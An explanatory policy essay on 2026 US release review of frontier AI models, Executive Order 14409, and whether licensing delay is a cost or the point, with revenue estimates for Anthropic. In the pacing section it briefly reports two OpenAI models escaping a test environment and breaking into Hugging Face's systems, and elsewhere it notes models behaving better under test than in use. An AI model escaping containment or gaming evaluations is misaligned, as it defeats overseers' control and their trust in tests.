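# Licensing delay for frontier AI: a cost, or the purpose of the licence?

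## What release review is, and how the United States came to practise it

Release review is the examination of a finished AI model by a government, or by a body that a government appoints, before the developer makes the model widely available. The models at issue are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a reviewer holds a finished model for 30 days. Some people see the delay as a drawback of the rule, because customers get a useful tool a month late and competitors, some of them foreign, get a month to catch up. Others see the delay as the rule's purpose, because it gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities and gives banks or hospitals time to repair their software before attackers have the model. The first group therefore sees a faster review as purely an improvement, while the second thinks it may defeat the rule's purpose.

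### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The definition is relative, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models.

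A licence is official permission that a developer must have before it trains or releases a model. A training licence comes before the model exists, so an official can judge only the plan, such as how large the training run will be or how well the company guards its computers. Delaying this licence delays everything that follows, including the developer's own use of the model. A release licence applies to a finished model, so examiners can run it and measure what it does. The developer can meanwhile keep using the model internally, for instance in its own AI research, but customers have to wait for it and the developer goes without the income they would have brought. Release review happens at this later stage, and it is a licence only if the developer needs the reviewer's consent to release the model.

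How a company plans to release a model also matters. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw or alter it at any time. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can recall such a model, so a review after release comes too late. In a limited release, a chosen group, such as security teams, gets access before the public does.

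Much of the quarrel turns on how three periods compare. Review time is the number of days between handing a model to the reviewer and being free to release it. Then there is the time that a useful test needs, which depends on what the testers are looking for. Follower lag is the time until a rival or an open-weight model matches the model under review. If the review is shorter than a useful test, the developer loses the days and the reviewer learns little. If it is longer than the follower lag, the reviewer is holding back one model while an equivalent is already in circulation. The case for delay is therefore strongest where

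useful test time ≤ review time < follower lag

and it weakens as either inequality fails. The condition is rough. Defenders can start repairing software before the tests end, and it matters whose hands the follower is in.

### The road to Executive Order 14409

American officials were testing unreleased models, by agreement with the companies, well before mid-2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or require public disclosure of the tests. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had nominally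 conducted 40 evaluations before deployment by May 2026. On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and within days it had deleted the details from its website.

By then the White House was already dealing with the subject because of one model. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could apparently find security flaws in the world's software, and gave access only to a small group of partners such as large technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

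Trump's advisers split. Görgen says Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw a national security emergency. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI "czar" until March and still advised the president, disagreed. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and that the government should harden American systems and leave American companies alone. His estimate of the follower lag weakens the case for release review less than he wanted, because even a 90-day review would fit inside six months.

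Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime, slow American development and give China the lead. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also called. Trump told reporters "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and said he wanted nothing to get in the way of that.

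According to The Washington Times (2026), companies also feared that a long window could delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. OpenAI nevertheless reportedly supported the order. The president's allies were divided too. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump-aligned figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

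Press accounts of the withdrawn draft conflict. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a review of "at least 90 days", and Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, wrote of stricter requirements than those Trump later signed. Defense One, in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), presented the clause against licensing as part of the new version. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full leaked text of the draft Trump declined to sign, which resolves most of the conflict. The draft set a window of "up to 90 days", made participation voluntary, and already contained the clause against licensing, word for word. A mandatory version may still have had backers inside the government, since a source told Axios that some people pushed for one, and Görgen mentions a rewrite to rule out mandatory licensing.

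Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two notable differences from the May draft. The government's window fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps "won the battle" of delaying the order but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

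The worry about China shortened the first window but did not change the rest of the design. Thirty days looks like the result of bargaining. Neither BGR's nor Axios's account of the talks mentions any estimate of how long it takes to test such a model.

### What section 3 provides

Most of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer defences. Release review occupies section 3, and the procedure there runs as follows:

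1. Several agencies develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building falls in that class.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
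4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The class covers fewer models than the term "frontier model" usually does, because only skill at hacking and related work counts towards the threshold. A model with alarming abilities in biology but modest ones in cybersecurity would fall outside it. On the day of signing, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

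Public release is not one of the four steps. As Just Security points out in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the 30 days of government access end when the trusted partners receive the model. O'Brien and Defense One make the usual mistake of describing them as ending with public release. The partners' access begins a period of limited release, but the order doesn't say how long that period lasts or define a trusted partner. If the partners kept a model to themselves for 60 days after a full government review, the public would wait 90 days. A developer and the government could even agree never to release it broadly. The order therefore limits the length of the first stage but not the total review time.

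It doesn't set a standard a model must meet to pass, either. The day before the planned ceremony, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the order would put off deciding what to do if the vetting turned up a dangerous model, and the signed text contains no answer. Section 3 gives officials, and then selected companies, early access to the model so that they can repair what it could break. The delay is therefore much closer to an intended result than to a side effect of paperwork.

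Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. That wording covers a licence to train as well as a licence to release. But it applies only to section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Defense One therefore went too far in writing that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing.

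### Why critics call it licensing all the same

De facto licensing is a review that is voluntary in law but that developers do not feel free to refuse. Sacks feared it before the order existed, and by August the left was making a similar charge for different reasons. The Center for American Progress points to what the administration did after the signing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use, and two weeks later OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited release at the government's request. The Center concedes that no single step makes a licensing regime, but argues that together they do, because a company that has seen a rival lose its product will take the next request as a threat.

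These actions do not contradict the wording of the disclaimer, since export controls rest on other law, though the Center also calls them a stark contradiction of the order. The disclaimer therefore gives less protection than Sacks and his allies, who had pushed for it, may have supposed.

Law firms found reasons for caution in the order's text alone. Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), noted that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, and that agencies could use this gap to create incentives for joining. Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Companies that plan around this voluntary window are treating it somewhat like a rule.

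Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom O'Brien quotes, welcomed the order as an imperfect step in the right direction and approved of the voluntary label. But he objected to the NSA director's discretion, calling it a "dangerous precedent" that a government could use against a company it was fighting. He was thinking of Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. On the populist right, Blaze Media mocked the White House in *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) for spending so much effort explaining what the order was not.

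Just Security offers another explanation for why voluntary rules bind, which is that the big developers benefit from them. They help write the framework and choose who gets early access, and they can present themselves as responsible while smaller competitors are left out. On this account, nobody needs to threaten OpenAI or Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, which fits this explanation, but companies afraid of the government would have said much the same, so their praise is weak evidence. It would be better evidence if a developer declined the review and then released a covered model without trouble.

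In July, after the export controls, the Congressional Research Service still described the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Unlike the critics, it worried that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Its description is legally correct because the order invokes no statute that would support a permit system, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block such a system without that backing. The word "licensing" fits only if it includes the pressure that the government can apply by other means, and the June episodes are good evidence that it can apply a great deal.

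The people who use the phrase want different remedies. Sacks wanted less review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules, which would include a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft, arguing that without a written process officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Much of this is a complaint about who decides and under what rules, and people can share it whether they see delay as a cost of the licence or as its purpose.

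### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

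The next day officials went through the framework behind closed doors with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an account of the meeting in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies that attended learned the contents. Officials told them that the tests would not apply to open-weight models for now, so the review leaves out the models that nobody can recall. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it is doubtful that the framework is final. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of soft compliance, in which a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

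Five Democratic senators had already written to ask for the criteria. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, which leaves them to guess at rules their larger rivals have read. The document was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

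At the end of that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Adam Conner, who had also written the Center for American Progress's critique, returned to the framework on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a worry industry had raised in May. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework limits the trusted-partner stage, during which the order sets no limit on the public's wait. Nothing in the news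 up to early December 2026 suggested that the framework had been published.

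## The case that delay is what a licence is for

People defend the wait before release for three reasons, which call for waits of very different lengths. Some want experts to test the model first and accept the delay because testing takes time. Others want the delay itself, so that banks, hospitals and software firms can prepare for what the model will let people do. Still others want AI to advance more slowly and see a licence as one way to slow it.

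If a test could find every dangerous ability in an afternoon, people who care only about testing would cut the wait to an afternoon. People who want time to prepare would still ask for weeks or months, because a faster test doesn't help a hospital repair its software sooner. For people who want slower progress, a licence with so short a wait would no longer serve its purpose. Several of the best-known proposals of 2026 mix these reasons, and some don't include a delay at all.

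### Delay as a by-product of testing

The argument from testing is that a new model may let people do serious damage, and that tests before release can find at least some of the abilities responsible. On this argument, a developer left to itself will test too little, because it loses sales every day it waits and other people would suffer most of the damage. A rule that keeps the model off the market until testers have finished would make the developer test more. This justifies delay only while testing is under way, so the review should end when the tests do.

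Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the example of medicines to explain approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling the product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. Many rules do only half of this. A government can demand test results without the power to refuse the product, or control who enters a market without requiring experiments.

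Making approval depend on evidence changes how a firm behaves. A drug company earns nothing from a new medicine until its trial results satisfy the agency, so every month without good evidence costs it a month of sales. The agency usually demands stronger evidence than the company would have sought itself, so the company runs more trials. A good reputation with the agency can also shorten later reviews of other drugs the company has in development. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of the system lies in the experiments, not in the agency's decision. If that held for AI, faster official decisions would save little time, because most of the wait would be spent learning about the model.

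Executive Order 14409 lacks this incentive. The government's access ends after at most 30 days, whatever anyone has found, so a developer that supplies thin evidence waits no longer than one that supplies good evidence. Developers can also decline to take part. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes this its main objection because a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

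Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come closest to proposing approval regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he took aircraft regulation as his model. A government agency or a government-authorised private tester would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

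Amodei names no waiting period. He also leaves it unclear whether a developer must show that its model is safe before selling it, or the government must show that the model is dangerous to keep it off the market. The developer has the same reason as a drug company to produce evidence quickly in the first case, but benefits from ambiguous results in the second. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he fears that AI will help discover more medicines than the system can handle, so he doesn't value delay for its own sake. But he allows that the most powerful AI may soon need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear material.

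In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under federal oversight, and industry would provide most of its funding. The scheme would begin much like the existing order, with developers volunteering their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis sets no time limit for this compulsory stage. His framework could cover foreign and open-weight models, whereas the government's tests leave out open-weight models for now. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

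Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for less than either of them. In a Financial Times article of 1 July, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would set safety standards and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". In the article's Arabic version, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (2026), he writes that countries would join by accepting the forum's rules, and that their companies would undergo regular audits and certification in return for dependable access to advanced systems.

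Altman mentions no waiting period. He warns that without global standards the only choice will be strict restrictions, which countries may impose separately, so he is partly offering the forum as a way to avoid them. His colleague Chris Lehane made the same argument at the G7 summit in June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes him as hoping that shared standards would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models".

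Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* is right that all three men want outsiders to examine frontier models before the public gets them. But they agree only on testing, and none of them proposes making a model wait any longer once it has passed.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying the FDA's approval regulation would suit frontier models badly, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and there are no well-established signs of catastrophic risk to test for.

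A drug regulator knows what it is approving, because the molecule stays the same afterwards. An AI model can change after approval. A developer or customer can train it further or connect it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. This makes it hard to decide when a model has become a new product that needs a new review. A model can also be dangerous before release because thieves can copy it, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some large training runs should need approval too, which would extend the licence from release to training.

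Regulators also know roughly how drugs go wrong. Liver damage is a familiar side effect with established measurements and statistics, and a large enough trial can show how likely it is. No such statistics exist for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened. Testers who try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour mostly look for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to those who ran financial stress tests before 2008 without including a bad enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

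These difficulties directly weaken the argument from testing, because an extra month of tests is wasted if they find nothing more. They are less serious in cybersecurity. Just Security points out that a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't, while people still argue about how to measure whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon. The argument is therefore strongest for the one danger the executive order covers, and weaker for some that might be worse.

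Supervision of AI is also thin. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but Carpenter and Ezell find no similar degree of oversight for AI developers. Even with drugs, regulators struggle to get evidence after approval. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. This supports the case for delay, since a company already selling its product has much less reason to finish the research.

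Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from experience. American drug law started in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products from sale, and didn't require review before sale until the 1930s. But they admit that this is a poor plan if one of those experiences may be catastrophic.

### Delay as time to adapt

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued for adaptation in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). When a model first gains a dangerous ability, only a few companies can afford to build one like it, but the cost falls quickly and many others soon can. Toner concludes that governments can't keep such an ability out of the wrong hands for good. But society can use the time between the first model and the cheap copies, which she calls an "adaptation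 buffer", to make the ability less harmful, for instance by repairing the software that attackers would target.

Toner's buffer is roughly the follower lag, so it exists without a licence, but a licence can stop the leading developer from ending it early. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new frontier model after 120 days. If the developer sells access to everyone on day 0, attackers get it at the same time as defenders. If the developer gives the model to defenders on day 0 and to the public on day 60, defenders get a 60-day head start. A review can't extend that head start beyond 120 days, because by then attackers can download an equivalent model.

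A public release doesn't always end the buffer, because a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse. A licence adds less the better those safeguards work.

Adaptation also requires someone outside the company to know what is coming, be able to respond, and act sooner because of the delay. If only officials saw the model, a hospital would have nothing to act on. The executive order's trusted-partner stage meets this requirement as written, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos worked similarly before the order. The value of such delays depends on how much the partners repair.

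On this view, the wait should last as long as the repairs take, even if the tests finish in a week. The right delay will differ between dangers. Amodei notes that in biology attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, so a delay long enough for software companies to fix most of the flaws a model can find might achieve little against a new pathogen. Some kinds of adaptation don't call for delaying model releases. Amodei also writes of "buying us time" to deal with lost jobs, but he would do it with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff.

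### Delay as a limit on the pace of AI

The best-known early demand for a slowdown, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a pause rather than licensing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. They wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

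The six-month moratorium did not depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from later that year, noted this gap in the calls for a moratorium and suggested that developers pause when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous abilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should do so. In 2025, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

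By 2026 the argument for a limit rested mainly on the automation of AI research:

1. AI systems may soon do most of the work of designing their successors, so that each generation arrives faster than the last.
2. People need time to understand a new system and to build controls for it, and that time doesn't shrink as fast.
3. Past some speed, developers will therefore build systems that nobody can control.
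4. Competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.
5. Something has to slow them all together.

Better tests would not settle the matter for people who accept these premises. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes. Xerxes thinks testers can tell whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Until testers can tell that too, Xerxes wants companies to have the option of slowing down together.

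That researcher was explaining why he or she had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies. The statement makes most of the argument above, but not its last step. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for a slowdown now or mention a licence or a review period. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to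 have no plan for one.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Mowshowitz soon counted 1,224. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. So many senior signatories are good evidence of alarm at the top of these companies, but weaker evidence of alarm among the staff as a whole. By a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. It is also much easier to support having the option to slow development than to support using it.

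Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had been too timid. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that security measures and oversight would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and that the way to deal with that danger is to avoid reaching that point. If he is right, a delay that ends in release only postpones the problem. An optimist whom Mowshowitz also quotes thinks extra time has become more valuable. He writes that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that six months might decide the outcome.

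A licence to release models is a weak tool for limiting the pace of AI development, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Shortly before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Release review also would not have kept the unreleased model from taking part. To control the pace, officials would need power over training or over companies' internal use of models.

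Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary", though he doesn't say what would make it necessary. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories in September to agree on a pacing framework immediately, and to keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capability. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later that month Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that he still called for global standards.

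Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to limit the pace of AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. He considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

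The approval requirement would be a licence in the ordinary sense. The pause is harder to defend on any of the three grounds, because its length would depend on how quickly the US government could set up a department. If Congress were slow, the pause would be long even if the models were harmless, but it might end before safety researchers had learned anything if Congress acted quickly.

The ban could also apply to more systems than its name suggests. Cappelletti describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary also includes systems that match it across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A literal reading might cover models already on sale, which would leave little for the licence to govern.

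### Why everybody would have to wait

A company that delays alone, for any of the three reasons, loses customers to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A rule that binds every company removes the option of going ahead while others wait.

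Say laboratory A has a model ready on day 0 and laboratory B has an equally good one ready on day 40. If A alone waits 60 days, B releases first and is 20 days ahead. If both must wait 60 days, A releases on day 60 and B on day 100, so A keeps its lead of 40 days. A delay of D days for everybody leaves every gap between companies under the rule as it was. But if A was L days ahead of a rival outside the rule, its lead shrinks to

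L − D

and the outsider gets ahead once D is greater than L.

How often A loses those days depends on what the licence stops. If A keeps developing its next model during the review, every release comes D days late but the delays don't add up. If each review also holds up work on the next model, A loses another D days with every generation, and after n generations its lead is L − nD. Such a 30-day hold would use up a six-month lead in six generations. A licence that limits the pace of development therefore depends far more on what foreign rivals do than one that only tests finished models. This calculation assumes that outsiders work independently. If they learn partly by copying released models, a delay slows them down too.

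A delay preserves the competitive order among the companies it covers only if they all wait roughly as long. The waits were unequal in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models for several weeks, as Nolan recounts, while OpenAI could still give GPT-5.6 to a limited group. Small companies may lose ground even under equal rules, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, as Axios notes.

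Someone must also be able to check for cheating. SiliconANGLE points out in its report on Altman's forum that inspectors can walk around an aircraft, but outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre. Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat more hopeful, because a large training run uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice. AI companies might prefer to police an agreement themselves, but Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, expects antitrust problems with a coordinated slowdown. Those problems are one practical reason to want a government rule.

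The hardest condition to meet is that rivals outside the rule, above all in China, must either stay behind for as long as the delay lasts or accept a similar delay. Amodei wants to keep them behind by tightening controls on the export of advanced chips, which he credits with much of America's lead. If the controls work, they increase L and make a delay at home easier to sustain. Some of the experts Nolan reports on would prefer an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification on both sides. The Sanders-Casar bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

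Carpenter and Ezell offer one encouraging precedent. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard rather than leading American regulators to relax theirs to compete. Many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. But no European government had to worry that approving a medicine a year late would leave it militarily weaker.

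## The case that delay is a loss

Critics of delay mostly accept that frontier models can be dangerous. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, calls the worries about cyberattacks legitimate. Dean Ball signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes him as favouring a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". But these critics oppose making each finished model wait for an official's permission. They think the wait sacrifices a great deal for little added safety.

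When a model's release is delayed, the developer can lose sales, the country can lose its lead over foreign rivals, and the public can miss out on a better tool. Critics often switch between these losses without saying so. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that its customers kept. Similarly, if OpenAI's model is stuck in review and a customer buys Anthropic's instead, OpenAI loses a sale but the United States loses almost nothing.

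### The short earning period

Ball made his main economic argument in an essay published on 26 June, when Fable was out of use and GPT-5.6 was in limited release. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he writes that developers spend an enormous amount training a frontier model and earn much of it back in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore uses up part of "the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work".

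If a model would stay ahead of its rivals for 13 weeks, a 30-day review that doesn't delay those rivals takes away a third of the developer's lead. If the review delays the rivals equally, the developer keeps its full lead and only receives its revenue a month late, which is a much smaller loss. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against unequal delays, like those of June, and in cases where American rules don't apply to the nearest rival.

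The argument is also mainly about the developer. When competition lowers margins, customers pay less, so a shorter period of high profits isn't in itself bad for the public. The public is worse off if developers can no longer recover their costs and so train fewer or weaker models. How likely that is depends on how much money a delay costs.

### What a week of delay costs

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough limit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives its revenue for the third quarter as $16,956 million. The quarter had 92 days, so

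$16,956 million ÷ 92 × 7 ≈ $1,290 million a week

The company would lose this $1.3 billion if it sold nothing at all for a week. A review holds back one new model while the older ones keep selling, and some customers who want the new one will simply buy it later. The sales lost in a week are closer to

R × u × (1 − p)

where R is weekly revenue, u is the proportion by which the new model would have raised it, and p is the share of those extra sales that customers only postpone. Anthropic doesn't publish u or p. If the model would have raised revenue by 20% and customers postponed half of the extra purchases, a week's delay would cost $129 million in sales. The loss in profit would be smaller still, since Anthropic would also save the cost of running the model for those customers.

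The limit does not hold if a new model would more than double revenue. Anthropic's total revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, but that growth was over three months and across everything it sold.

A standing rule needs a different calculation, because it would delay every model. If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models, a permanent 30-day wait would leave its revenue each day where it would otherwise have been 30 days earlier. Revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, so the reduction would be

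1 − 1.47^(−30/92) ≈ 12%

or about $2 billion a quarter. At the second quarter's pace it would be about 25%. Both figures are too high, because Anthropic also grows by finding new customers for models it already has. They do show that a fixed delay costs more the faster the business grows.

Some evidence comes from Fable, which Anthropic released on 9 June, disabled on 12 June and brought back on 1 July. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, because the company's fast-growing programming tool ran on older models that the government had not restricted. But FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's stock-market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once Fable was back. These figures are one forecaster's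 judgements and don't measure the sales Anthropic lost.

Later figures also give no sign of a large loss. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Fable was on sale the whole time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests other causes for the slowdown, including customers' dislike of several Claude models, the terms on which Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and an impressive rival from OpenAI.

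A delay could cost a company more than the sales it loses during those weeks. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. If a delay drives away a customer who is just starting to use AI, the company loses that growth as well as the customer's current spending. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the past year, so losing a few of them could matter.

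Idle computers are another cost. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, or about $380 million a week. If an unexpected delay left a tenth of that capacity idle, the company would waste about $38 million a week, although it could probably use many of the machines for research.

A delay can also make it harder to raise money. In June Semafor wrote that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market. Anthropic nevertheless priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast.

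### What Anthropic told investors

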